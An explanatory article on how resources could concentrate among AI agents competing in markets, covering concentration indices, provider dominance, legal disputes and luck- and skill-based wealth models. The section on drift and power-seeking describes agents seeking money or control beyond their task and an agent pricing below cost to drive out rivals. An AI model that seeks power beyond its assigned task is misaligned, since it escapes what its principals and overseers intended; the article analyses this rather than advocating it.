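# Resource concentration among AI agents in shared markets

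## What concentration means when the traders are AI agents

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions, such as bids or purchases, without anyone approving each step. Its principal is the person or firm that it acts for and that keeps what it gains. Simple agents have traded on financial exchanges for decades. Most recent general-purpose agents run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and can do tasks that nobody programmed in detail, such as finding a coffee machine at a good price and ordering it.

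Many AI agents with different principals now compete in the same markets for money, customers and capacity. Concentration is the degree to which a few participants hold most of these resources. It could arise because someone wanted it, or without anyone intending it, as each agent pursues its own task. Unintended concentration is harder to notice and harder to blame on anyone.

### What agents do in markets in late 2026

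George Colville of the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly think tank, dates the arrival of AI agents for ordinary consumers to the middle of 2026. Since then, he writes in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents. Expert users started earlier, and have had agents run cafes, compare health insurance plans, and book restaurants and tennis courts. The bookings involve rivalry on a small scale, because an agent that reserves a table at eight on Friday prevents another agent from getting it.

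The best-known dispute is over shopping and involves Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity that can search Amazon's store and buy things for its user. Amazon sued, and a federal judge blocked the agent. The Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, threw out the judge's order on August 4, 2026 (Manchon, 2026, *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*), but the case continues.

AI agents still place very few orders. More than half of shoppers used AI to help them choose on Black Friday 2026, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150 (Manic, *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, 2026). Automated purchasing had not reached the French market when the country's competition authority examined it in summer 2026 (Autorité de la concurrence, *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*, 2026). The long records of agents competing with each other come from trading bots, which are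 older and cruder.

Agents also compete for the computing power they run on. Providers sell it by the token (a fragment of text that a model reads or writes) or by subscription. The full French text of the opinion, *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), lists higher usage limits among the benefits of paid subscriptions. These limits are quotas, which cap how much of a service an account may use in a given period. A principal with more money can therefore buy more work from agents.

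### Drift, head starts and power-seeking

A testable version of the worry is that market shares grow more unequal over time, and stay unequal, even though each agent only pursues the task its principal gave it.

Chance alone can make agents' holdings "grow more unequal." If ten identical agents start with $100 each and chance decides one round of trades, their holdings will almost certainly end up less equal. A single before-and-after comparison is therefore very little evidence of concentration. To count as concentration, the gap has to keep widening, or at least settle well above what one round of luck would produce.

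"Stay unequal" can mean that sales are concentrated in every period or, more strongly, that the same agents stay on top. Suppose one of ten agents takes half of all sales each month, the other nine split the rest equally, and a different agent leads each month. Every month has a dominant seller, but after ten months each agent has taken exactly 10% of the total. For someone worried about lasting control of a market, who leads matters as much as how much the leader holds, and an inequality index alone does not show who leads.

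Drift is different from inequality that exists at the start, which is the main subject of *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026). The paper divides starting inequality into availability (whether someone can get and use an agent), quality (how capable, fast and reliable the agent is) and quantity (how many agents someone can run at once). A firm running a thousand copies of an excellent agent may well beat a household with one mediocre agent on the first day, before any drift.

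The distinction is harder to draw when early gains fund later ones. Suppose one agent earns two dollars a day and its rival earns one. If nothing else changes, the better agent's share of their combined earnings stays at two thirds. But if its principal spends the money on a stronger model or more copies, and these earn more, its share can rise. This is cumulative advantage, in which having more now raises the chance or size of later gains. It counts as drift even when a head start triggers it.

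Sharp and colleagues describe one such loop, in which a dominant firm uses its own data to make better agents, the better service attracts more users, and those users generate more data. They also give reasons such loops could stall. Running a model keeps getting cheaper, which could let a startup do work that used to need a large staff. Extra copies of near-identical agents may also add little, because their outputs overlap. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question that their paper, a conceptual framework, does not answer.

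Power-seeking is about an agent's aims. It means trying to gain money, access or control beyond what the task calls for, for instance because these would be useful for almost anything the agent might do later. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) treat power-seeking and resource concentration separately. They list resource concentration with herding and collusion as behaviours that may emerge when agents pursue their own objectives under shared rules at scale. They mention power-seeking elsewhere, as something agents may exhibit when their objectives conflict with ethical norms. Because this is a position paper, its claim about concentration is a hypothesis rather than evidence.

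Evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Showing drift takes a record of shares over time, plus the instructions the agents were working from. Showing power-seeking takes some view of what an agent was after, for example from its reasoning, or from a test in which grabbing resources does nothing for the task. A population of agents that all pass such a test could still end up with one of them holding nearly everything. Some remedies don't depend on motives at all: if agents of well-resourced users keep taking the scarce appointment slots, Lee and colleagues suggest that the platform could cap what each may take or set up priority queues. (Their example is partly a head start, since the users were well resourced to begin with.)

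An agent told to maximise profit may price below cost until its rival closes, and then raise prices. This is a borderline case, but under the wording above it counts as drift, because the agent is doing its job. Someone who thinks that an instruction to maximise profit is already a request for market power could reasonably classify it differently.

### Measuring concentration

A participant's share is its holdings divided by the total holdings of all participants. Shares in the same market can differ depending on whether holdings are measured by sales in a month, wealth on a given day or computing capacity. The top-*k* share is the combined share of the *k* largest participants. It is easy to read, but it doesn't show how holdings are divided among those *k* participants.

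The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) uses every share. With $s_i$ as the share of participant $i$, written as a fraction, it is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (100\,s_i)^2$$

The HHI runs from near 0, when there are many small holders, to 10,000, when there is only one. Squaring the shares gives large holders extra weight. If you pick two dollars at random from the market, the chance that both belong to the same participant is the HHI divided by 10,000. The inverse, 10,000 divided by the HHI, is the effective number, which is how many equal-sized participants would give the same index.

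If ten agents hold 10% each, their squared shares sum to an HHI of 1,000, and the effective number is 10. If one agent instead holds 50% and the other nine split the rest equally, the large agent contributes 2,500 to the HHI. Each of the others holds about 5.56% and contributes about 30.9, for a combined 278. The HHI is then about 2,778 and the effective number 3.6. By this measure, the market is about as concentrated as one with three or four equal agents, although ten are still trading.

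The Gini coefficient asks how far apart participants are from each other. It takes the average gap between all pairs and divides it by twice the average holding:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\,\bar{x}}$$

Here $x_i$ is what participant $i$ holds, $\bar{x}$ is the average holding and $n$ is the number of participants. The coefficient is 0 when all participants hold the same amount and nearly 1 when one holds everything.

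These measures can give opposite results. If 100 of 1,000 agents hold everything in equal parts, each holder has ten times the average. There is an 18% chance that one of two randomly drawn agents is a holder and the other has nothing, in which case the gap between them is ten times the average holding. Otherwise the gap is zero. The average gap is therefore 1.8 times the average holding, and the Gini is half of that, 0.9, which is extreme. The HHI is only 100, because each holder has 1% of the market.

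| Market | Largest share | HHI | Effective number | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 equal agents | 10% | 1,000 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 agent with 50%, 9 splitting the rest | 50% | 2,778 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 agents, 100 holding everything equally | 1% | 100 | 100 | 0.9 |
| 2 equal agents | 50% | 5,000 | 2 | 0 |

The two measures disagree because agents with nothing add zero to the HHI but still count in the Gini. Removing the 900 agents with nothing lowers the Gini from 0.9 to 0 and leaves the HHI at 100. This matters in markets where agents go bankrupt and cannot return, because measured inequality can rise sharply or disappear depending on whether the analyst keeps counting the bankrupt agents. A Gini reported without that detail is hard to interpret. The HHI is usually the better guide to who could control a market, and the Gini to how the typical participant fares.

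### Four levels at which concentration can occur

Any of these numbers also depends on whose shares are counted. Concentration can occur among the agents, their principals, the companies whose models run the agents (the providers), or the sellers the agents choose.

When one principal runs many agents, concentration measured by agent differs from concentration measured by principal. Suppose 1,000 trading bots hold equal amounts, but one firm owns 400 of them and 600 people own one each. The HHI is 10 if we count by agent but about 1,606 if we count by principal, which gives an effective number of principals a little above 6. Agents are easy to copy, so counting by agent can make almost any market look dispersed.

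Another reason to count principals applies to bots that follow fixed strategies. Lee and colleagues argue that trading algorithms on exchanges make up a society of the firms operating them, because those firms' choices produce the algorithms' patterns. The appeals court in the Amazon case similarly attributed an agent's conduct to its user. Manchon quotes the judges as writing that, since Comet acts only on its user's instruction, "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers".

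The French inquiry gives figures for several levels of roughly the same activity. The market is extremely dispersed among users. The Autorité notes that OpenAI alone reported more than 900 million weekly users in March 2026. The market is much more concentrated among providers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the world market in May 2026, according to figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower reported by the trade publication PPC Land. Even if the three split that 84% equally, at 28% each, they would contribute 2,352 to the HHI, so the effective number of providers is at most about 4.3.

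Agents' visits to websites again look dispersed. PPC Land describes an experiment in which the authority put 550 shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini, Google's assistant, and logged the sites they visited. The ten most visited sites received only 24% of all visits, though the authority calls the test illustrative and not statistically significant. Many of the visits were to sites like Reddit and YouTube, where agents gather opinions, so the low share doesn't imply that purchases are dispersed. Visits were more concentrated when the questions were about completing a purchase, with Gemini turning to the price-comparison site Idealo 87% of the time and to the retailer Cdiscount 62.5% of the time.

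Manchon points out that somebody searching Amazon can scroll past the sponsored results, but an agent returns a short list and the shopper never sees what it left out. If many agents run on the same few models, they may also leave out the same sellers, a problem called algorithmic monoculture.

Counting providers by agent brand can understate how much depends on a few models, since Perplexity's agent runs on models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The unit counted also matters. Forter, a fraud-prevention vendor, found that Meta's agent Muse placed 53% of agents' orders, according to the November 30 issue of The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026). Meta is not among the top three companies in the French figures. Part of the difference may be timing, since the personal agents came out between the two counts, and Forter presumably sees only the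 shops it serves. Still, a 53% share puts the HHI for orders above 2,800 regardless of the other providers' shares, and both counts suggest a concentrated market.

### The argument about control by agent providers

*Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, a November 2026 report from the Open Markets Institute, is about the companies that provide agents. Colville argues that Google, Microsoft and Meta can place their agents inside products people already use and connect them to data that rivals cannot get. Colville counts 29 such products for Google and 18 for Microsoft, from phones and browsers to email and maps. If one or a few providers came to dominate and users could not easily leave, a provider could charge merchants excessive commissions, favour partners and advertisers in its agent's recommendations, and use personal data to set individual prices for shoppers.

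In an earlier report, presented in the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, Sally Hubbard raises the related question of whom AI agents are loyal to. Lawyers and estate agents have legal duties to their clients, but an AI agent comes from a company with its own shareholders, and one that finds someone a plane ticket might be taking a cut. Hubbard wants the law to put comparable duties on AI agents that do such work.

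This is mostly a different process from drift among agents, because the companies involved pursue market share deliberately. It still affects drift, since a provider's commissions and rankings help decide which sellers and principals gain. Resources could also stay evenly divided among agents while a fee on every transaction moved money to the company that runs them.

The argument is plausible as a forecast, but it depends mainly on whether users are locked in to their agents. Colville accepts that the risks are lower where users can easily change agent. The Autorité found that users often run several agents in parallel, which limits lock-in, and that OpenAI and Anthropic grew large without controlling the whole supply chain. But it also found that moving a user's history from one agent to another is technically hard, and that growing is much harder for a newcomer than entering. Gahntz (2026),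 in *Who Wins AI?*, treats the structure of the AI market as unsettled and sketches four futures for it, which depend on how much capital it takes to compete and whether models become interchangeable. He expects the market to belong to Big Tech only if competing stays expensive and models stay distinct. For the future in which competing is cheap and models are interchangeable, he compares models to medicines whose patents have run out.

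## Mathematical models in which luck alone concentrates wealth

Wealth can become concentrated among a few agents even if all the agents are equally skilled and differ only in luck. Whether this happens depends mainly on how the size or probability of an agent's next gain varies with what it already has. Mathematicians, economists and physicists have worked out the consequences in three simple models. The models don't involve AI, and their participants could be people, firms or programs. Better information can also make wealth grow faster, but no participant in these models has better information than the others.

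The most extreme outcome is wealth condensation, in which one or a few participants hold a fixed fraction of all wealth no matter how large the population is.

### Proportional random growth

In 1931 Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's percentage growth does not depend on its size. Under this rule, known as Gibrat's law, a shop with $100,000 in sales is as likely to grow by 10% next year as a chain with $100 million.

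Applied to wealth, the rule means that luck multiplies each participant's holdings by a random factor every period. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

$$\ln W_t = \ln W_0 + r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_t$$

Here $W_t$ is wealth after $t$ periods, and each $r$ is the logarithm of one period's factor. If these terms are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, their variances add, so the variance of log wealth among participants who started equal is $\sigma^2 t$ after $t$ periods. This variance grows without limit because the model has no mechanism that brings participants who got ahead back towards the others.

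Suppose a coin flip multiplies each participant's wealth by either 1.105 or 0.905 every period, which makes σ equal to 0.1. In a very large population that starts out equal, inequality grows like this:

| Periods | Standard deviation of log wealth | Gini | Share of the richest 1% | Median wealth as % of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% | 100% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.52 | 9% | 61% |
| 400 | 2 | 0.84 | 37% | 14% |
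| 900 | 3 | 0.97 | 75% | 1% |

The median participant in this example has as much money after 900 periods as at the start, but falls behind the average because a few very lucky participants raise it. *A Fokker-Planck approach to a stochastic multiplicative wealth model with taxation* (2026) describes the same process as a gradual condensation of the population into the poorest layer. Economic growth that raises everyone's wealth by the same percentage doesn't reduce this concentration, because it leaves all shares unchanged.

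The outcome is more extreme in a finite population. In *Instability and Concentration in the Distribution of Wealth*, Fernholz and Fernholz (2014) studied households with equal patience and ability whose investments differ only in luck. They found that without redistribution, wealth eventually concentrates entirely at the top. More precisely, the richest household's share, averaged over time, approaches 100% (Fernholz, *Instability and Concentration*, presentation, 2014).

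The position of richest household still changes hands, because the gap in log wealth between two such households is itself a random walk, which eventually returns to zero. The waits between changes tend to get longer.

### Trade as a counterweight

*A Model of Economic Mobility and the Distribution of Wealth* (Fernholz, 2016) presents a later model with finite lifetimes. Two factors determine inequality in this model. Individual investment risk raises it, and the tendency of wealth to return to the average lowers it.

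Trade can supply that tendency. Bouchaud and Mézard (2000), in *Wealth condensation in a simple model of economy*, combined random returns with exchange. Each participant spends a fraction *J* of its wealth per unit of time on what others sell, and receives part of what the others spend. If everyone trades equally with everyone, wealth changes as follows:

$$\frac{dW_i}{dt} = \eta_i W_i + J(\overline{W} - W_i)$$

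The random return $\eta_i$ has variance 2σ², and $\overline{W}$ is average wealth. The second term moves each participant's wealth towards the average, since a participant with twice the average wealth spends twice as much as it receives.

Wealth relative to the average then settles into a stable distribution. Its upper end follows a power law, meaning that the chance of holding more than some large amount *w* falls in proportion to *w* to the power −μ, with

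$$\mu = 1 + \frac{J}{\sigma^2}$$

A larger μ means fewer very rich participants. When μ is above 1, nobody in a very large population holds a noticeable share of the wealth. When μ is below 1, a few participants do, and the sum of squared shares averages 1 − μ. At μ = 0.5, the average HHI is 5,000 whether the population is a thousand or a million, the same as if two participants each held half the wealth.

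When everyone trades with everyone, μ is always above 1 and wealth does not condense, a result that *Fluctuations and multifractality in stochastic models of interface growth and population dynamics* (2026) restates. But when Bouchaud and Mézard simulated participants with four trading partners on average, wealth condensed once *J*/σ² fell below about 0.3. If participants sit in a line or on a flat grid and trade only with their neighbours, wealth always condenses in large populations. More trade, especially between distant participants, reduces inequality in this model.

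That conclusion depends on treating a purchase as a loss to the buyer. *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling* (Greenberg and Gao, 2023) reports an objection by Scafetta and colleagues that someone who buys an item at a fair price still owns something worth what they paid, so wealth should change hands only when the price is wrong. When wealth moves only through such errors, trade can have the opposite effect, as the yard-sale model below shows.

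### The Pólya urn and preferential attachment

Market shares can also concentrate when nobody ever loses anything. In a Pólya urn, customers arrive one at a time and each picks a seller, with odds that depend on how many customers the sellers already have. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, analyse a general version of this model. In the most common case, a seller with $X_i$ customers attracts the next one with probability

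$$P(i) = \frac{X_i^{\,g}}{X_1^{\,g} + X_2^{\,g} + \dots + X_A^{\,g}}$$

where *A* is the number of sellers. The exponent *g* measures how strongly customers follow earlier customers. Having twice as many customers as a rival makes a seller twice as likely to get the next one if *g* is 1, and four times as likely if *g* is 2.

To see why 1 is the dividing line, take a market with two sellers, one of which has 80% of the customers:

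| *g* | Leader's chance of getting the next customer | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | Equal shares |
| 1 | 80% | Random but lasting shares |
| 2 | 94% | Monopoly |

When *g* is below 1, the leader attracts new customers at a lower rate than its current share, so its share falls toward an equal split, whatever the starting position. If *g* is also above one half, one seller eventually takes a permanent lead, as Oliveira explains in *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion*. That lead, measured in customers, becomes negligible relative to the size of the market.

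When *g* is exactly 1, the leader's chance of getting the next customer equals its share, so its expected share never changes. Each new customer moves the shares less than the one before, because the market is larger. The shares therefore settle, but at values that depend on early luck. If two sellers start with one customer each, every final split is equally likely. With ten such sellers, the final HHI averages about 1,818, up from 1,000 at the start.

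Luck matters much less in a market that starts large. If the ten sellers begin with 100 customers each, a seller's final share typically differs from 10% by about one percentage point, compared with nine points if they begin with one customer each. Having many sellers also prevents any one of them from dominating. When *A* sellers start equal, the largest ends up with a share of roughly (ln *A*)/*A*, according to *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns* (2024). For 1,000 sellers, this is under 1%.

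The case of *g* above 1 is easiest to understand as a race in which each seller collects customers independently, and a seller with *k* customers waits on average 1/*k*^*g* units of time for the next one. Gottfried and Grosskinsky use the fact that this race produces the same order of sales as the urn. If *g* is 2, the average waits are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and their infinite sum is only about 1.64, so every seller would reach infinitely many customers in a finite time. The first seller to do so makes every sale from some point on, because the others have only finitely many customers at that moment. If *g* is 1, the average waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to infinity, so no seller reaches infinitely many customers in a finite time.

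A small early lead can decide which seller becomes the monopolist. Gottfried and Grosskinsky review a theorem showing that if *g* is 2 and two sellers start with 620 and 580 customers, the larger has about a 98% chance of becoming the monopolist. In *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, Oliveira (2009) found more generally that a seller with a clear majority in a large market will very probably never fall far below that share.

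The models so far have a constant number of sellers. *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks*, by Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz, adds one newcomer at each step, which links to an existing participant, again with odds proportional to size to the power *g*. This is called preferential attachment, and an example is a new scientific paper citing an older one. If *g* is 1, the largest participant's size grows only with the square root of the number of entrants, so after a million entries it has on the order of a thousand links, a tiny share of the total. If *g* is above 1, nearly all newcomers link to the same participant, so entry does not break up the monopoly.

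*g* is hard to measure. Krapivsky and colleagues point out that values between about 0.8 and 1 produce nearly the same distribution among participants with up to 1,000 links. They examined data on 783,339 papers and found that the highest citation count, 8,904, fits either a *g* of about 0.86 or a version of the model in which *g* is effectively 1. Estimates from agent markets could have the same problem, which matters because the forecast changes completely at 1.

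### The yard-sale model

Anirban Chakraborti proposed the yard-sale model in 2002, and the science writer Brian Hayes named it the same year. Two randomly chosen participants meet and bet a fraction *f* of the poorer one's wealth on a fair coin flip. The coin flip represents pricing errors, such as when one side of a deal unknowingly pays too much.

Hayes chose the yard-sale rule, under which neither side has a reason to refuse a trade, over an earlier rule in which the loser hands over a fraction of its own wealth. Under the earlier rule, a rich participant loses on average whenever it trades with a poorer one, so it would refuse to trade unless tricked. Hayes therefore called it the theft-and-fraud model, according to *An H theorem for Boltzmann's equation for the Yard-Sale Model* (Boghosian, Johnson and Marcq, 2014).

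Let *f* be 0.2, and suppose a participant with $100 trades twice with much richer partners. If it wins and then loses, it goes from $100 to $120 and then to $96, because the second stake is 20% of $120. If it loses first, it goes to $80 and then also to $96. Its expected log wealth changes per trade by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1.2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(0.8) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(0.96) \approx -0.020$$

Suppose a participant starts with $100 and, in each trade, has an equal chance of gaining or losing 20% of its current wealth. Its expected wealth stays at $100, since equal chances of $120 and $80 average $100. But if it stays the poorer side for 100 trades and wins exactly half, it is left with about $13. A small number of participants with long winning streaks keep the average at $100.

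For a partner with $1,000, the $20 at stake is 2% of its wealth, and its expected log wealth falls by only about 0.0002. The poorer side's expected log wealth falls a hundred times as fast, so the typical gap between them widens.

Börgers and Greengard (2023), in *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model*, give a short proof that one participant ends up with everything. It uses the sum of squared shares, which is the HHI divided by 10,000. If the two sides hold shares *a* and *b* of all wealth and the stake is a share ω, then averaging over the coin flip gives

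$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(a-\omega)^2 + (b+\omega)^2\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(a+\omega)^2 + (b-\omega)^2\right] = a^2 + b^2 + 2\omega^2$$

Every trade therefore raises the expected HHI. With ten equal participants and *f* = 0.2, the first trade takes it from 1,000 to 1,008, whoever wins. But the sum of squared shares can't exceed 1, so the stakes must shrink towards zero. Since any two participants may meet, this can only happen if the wealth of all but one participant also shrinks towards zero.

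A participant's chance of ending up with all the wealth equals their initial share of it. Börgers and Greengard note that staking a smaller fraction when one is the poorer side does not change this chance.

The result does depend on the stakes. Greenberg and Gao describe a model in which participants bet a fixed amount, say $1, and someone with nothing can win but not lose. Wealth then settles into an exponential distribution, with a Gini of 0.5 and an effective number of about half the population. In another version, participants who reach zero have to leave, and one participant eventually holds everything. The bets are the same in both, but in the second version bankruptcy is an absorbing state, a condition that a participant cannot leave. (Chance can ruin identical LLM agents in a similar way.)

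### Redistribution and an advantage for the richer side

A modest edge for the poorer side is enough to prevent condensation. Moukarzel and colleagues worked out the chance of winning that it needs, and Greenberg and Gao give their formula:

$$p^* = \frac{\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)}{\ln\!\left(\frac{1+f}{1-f}\right)}$$

At this win probability, trading leaves the poorer side's expected log wealth unchanged. The probability is about 55% for *f* = 0.2 and 50.5% for *f* = 0.02.

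*Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds two opposing forces to the yard-sale model. Everyone pays a fraction of their wealth, at a rate τ, into a pool that is split equally. The richer side of each trade has a better than even chance of winning, by a margin that is proportional to the difference in wealth and whose strength is set by a parameter ζ. *The Nonuniversality of Wealth Distribution Tails Near Wealth Condensation Criticality* (Polk and Boghosian, 2020) gives the lower mortgage rates that rich borrowers pay as a real example of this advantage.

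The critical point is where the two parameters are equal. If ζ is at or below τ, no participant keeps a noticeable share of the wealth of a very large population. Above that point a single participant, the oligarch, ends up with the share

$$c = 1 - \frac{\tau}{\zeta}$$

An advantage 25% stronger than redistribution gives the oligarch 20% of all wealth, and an advantage twice as strong as redistribution gives it half. The rest stays spread among the other participants. In simulations with 64 to 512 participants, the richest one's share came closer to this formula as the number of participants rose.

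The formula follows from how the oligarch's share changes over time. Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and Wang (2016), in *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange*, derived the equation

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = c\,[\,\zeta(1-c) - \tau\,]$$

The oligarch gains at a rate proportional to the wealth that others hold, 1 − *c*, so this rate falls as its share *c* grows. It also pays tax at the rate τ. Its share stops rising when ζ(1 − *c*) equals τ, which gives the formula above.

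How abruptly wealth concentrates also depends on the form of the advantage. When Moukarzel and colleagues gave the richer side a fixed edge, however small the difference in wealth, the model switched abruptly to one participant owning everything. If the edge is instead proportional to the difference, the oligarch's share rises gradually from zero once ζ passes τ.

When the rich have no advantage in trades, a small amount of redistribution greatly reduces inequality. Boghosian and colleagues fitted a formula relating the Gini coefficient to the rate of redistribution. By that formula, if participants stake 10% of the poorer side's wealth per trade, a tax of about 0.23% of wealth per trade holds the Gini at 0.5. Lowering it to 0.25 takes a tax about six times as high.

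Börgers and Greengard point out that any tax, however small, prevents one participant from owning everything, because everyone gets an equal share of the proceeds. But with 1,000 participants and a 1% tax per trade, this guarantees each participant only 0.001% of the total.

Models of this family fit national data closely. Polk and Boghosian report that a version that allows debt fitted the US wealth distribution between 1989 and 2016 with average errors of at most 0.16%, and that all 14 European countries they examined were close to the critical point. But a close fit is only modest evidence that wealth concentrates through coin-flip trades, because other mechanisms can produce the same distribution. Greenberg and Gao mention one random-exchange model whose results also arise in a market of rational traders with changing tastes.

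Greenberg and Gao also argue more broadly that researchers in this field have shown that chance can produce great inequality but have not identified the processes that produce it in real economies. Most of the models leave out production, wages and firms, and some assume differences between participants, such as how much they save, without explaining where those differences come from. Greenberg and Gao see more promise in models like Ian Wright's from 2005, in which equal participants hire each other at random and separate into employers, employees and the unemployed.

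### How well the assumptions fit agent markets

The most important assumption in both the yard-sale model and proportional growth is that stakes depend on wealth. This is plausible for a trading bot that reinvests its profits, but much less so for a shopping agent with a fixed budget.

Principals may also withdraw what their agents earn. Suppose each agent earns $2 a day on average, with a standard deviation of $10, and reinvests nothing. After 100 days it has earned about $200, give or take $100. After 10,000 days it has earned about $20,000, give or take $1,000. The differences between agents grow in dollars but shrink relative to total earnings, so the agents' shares of the total become more equal.

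Fixed total wealth is an unrealistic assumption, but dropping it may change little. Polk and Boghosian note that increasing everyone's wealth by a fixed amount or by the same percentage does not affect the long-run shape of the distribution in the yard-sale model. Who receives the new wealth matters more. Greenberg and Gao describe a yard-sale model in which new wealth goes to participants in proportion to their existing wealth raised to some power. If the power is below 1, so that the poor get more than their current share, the distribution stabilises. If it is 1 or above, wealth condenses as before.

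The yard-sale model's more serious omission is gains from trade. In the model one side's gain is always the other's loss, whereas people normally trade because both expect to benefit. With *f* = 0.2, a benefit worth about 2% of the poorer side's wealth per trade would cancel its typical loss. Equal dollar gains tend to close the gap because they are a larger percentage of the poorer side's wealth, but gains proportional to wealth don't reduce inequality at all. An agent that regularly overpays by a few per cent for things its principal values highly is therefore not heading for the ruin the model describes.

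Agent markets have rough equivalents of both of Boghosian's parameters. A free usage allowance that is the same for every account adds proportionally more to a small participant's resources than to a large one's, so it works somewhat like redistribution. Volume discounts, or faster models for those who can pay, favour the richer side. Predicting an oligarch's share would require estimating the strength of both effects in a real market and expressing them in the same units.

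The yard-sale model also assumes that no new agents enter the market, but in practice anyone with some money can start one. Because each trade is fair, an oligarch's expected wealth stays constant. If it owns the whole market and newcomers then bring in as much wealth as it has, its expected share falls to one half. The market could still be highly concentrated at any moment, and a lucky newcomer could become the next oligarch. If trades favored the richer side, entry would do less to reduce an oligarch's expected share.

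Extra copies of an existing agent count as entry only if they bring new money. A principal who splits $1,000 among ten copies gains nothing in the yard-sale model, because the chance that one of them ends up with everything still equals the principal's initial share of the total money.

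## Mathematical models in which skill, money or scale concentrates wealth

An agent that predicts slightly better than its rivals can end up with almost all the money in a market if it keeps reinvesting what it wins. In luck models such as the yard-sale model, every participant has the same ability. In other models, participants differ in skill, or wealth and size bring further advantages.

### The growth gap in a shared betting pool

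In a betting pool like those at racetracks, all stakes go into one pot, and everyone who backed the outcome that occurs splits it in proportion to their stakes. Suppose agent 1 bets all its wealth every round and puts a fraction $b_1(x)$ of it on outcome *x*. If $B(x)$ is the fraction of the whole pot on *x*, and *x* occurs, each dollar staked on *x* pays $1/B(x)$ dollars. Agent 1's wealth therefore changes by the factor $b_1(x)/B(x)$. Agent 2 faces the same odds, so $B(x)$ cancels when we compare them:

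$$\frac{b_1(x)/B(x)}{b_2(x)/B(x)} = \frac{b_1(x)}{b_2(x)}$$

Other bettors affect both agents' growth rates, but not the difference between them. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) derives the same result for asset markets, where prices take the place of odds.

Now suppose each agent sees a private signal, works out the correct probabilities given that signal, and spreads its wealth in proportion to them. This is the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected growth of log wealth. Let *G* be that growth per round, and let $q(x)$ be the probability of *x* for someone without a signal. Taking logarithms and averaging gives

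$$G_1 - G_2 = E\left[\ln\frac{b_1(X)}{q(X)}\right] - E\left[\ln\frac{b_2(X)}{q(X)}\right] = I_1 - I_2$$

where $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the amounts of information that the two signals carry about the outcome. The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. Learning the result of a fair coin flip is worth ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

Suppose agent 1 always sees the coin correctly, while agent 2's sensor is wrong 10% of the time, which makes its signal worth 0.368 nats. The numbers come from *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026), which tested the formula on LLM agents. The growth gap is 0.325 nats per round. After 40 rounds the expected gap in log wealth is 13, so agents that started with equal wealth typically differ by a factor of about 440,000.

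Most of that comes from the few rounds in which the sensor is wrong. Agent 2 puts 90% of its wealth on what its sensor shows, so the ratio of agent 1's wealth to agent 2's grows by only 11% when the sensor is right, but tenfold when it is wrong. The sensor is wrong in an average of four out of 40 rounds, and four errors alone multiply the ratio by 10,000.

Real differences in skill are often much smaller. If an event has a 55% chance, and agent 1 bets 55% of its wealth on it while agent 2 bets 50%, the gap is about 0.005 nats per bet:

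| Bets | Expected gap in log wealth | Typical wealth ratio | Chance that the worse predictor is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 150 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 6 × 10²¹ | Less than 1 in a million |

Skill matters more over time because its effect grows in proportion to the number of bets, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. After 100 bets, an observer could easily mistake the worse predictor for the better one, but an agent that bets once a minute makes about 10,000 bets in a week.

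The cancellation is exact only if both agents bet all their money each round. An agent can do this safely only if it bets some of the money on every possible outcome. Agent 1 in the coin example bets everything on one side, so a single sensor error would ruin it. Easley and colleagues note that an agent which keeps betting nothing on a possible outcome eventually loses its whole share of the market.

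### Market selection

Economists call this shift of wealth towards better predictors "market selection". Armen Alchian (1950) and Milton Friedman (1953) used versions of the idea to argue that surviving firms would behave as if they maximised profits, even if nobody in them tried to. Blume and Easley's *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) reviews later attempts to prove it.

In 1992 the same two economists showed that if one trader's rule gives its share of wealth the highest expected growth rate, that trader eventually owns everything. A trader has such a rule if it bets in proportion to the true probabilities and saves at least as large a fraction of its wealth as anyone else. If no trader does this, the winner may not be the most accurate predictor.

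Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, obtained a stronger result by letting traders choose how much to save. If all traders are equally patient, those who predict accurately drive out those who don't. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to a broad class of economies with complete markets, where traders can bet on every possible outcome. In these economies, survival depends only on traders' patience and beliefs, not on their taste for risk.

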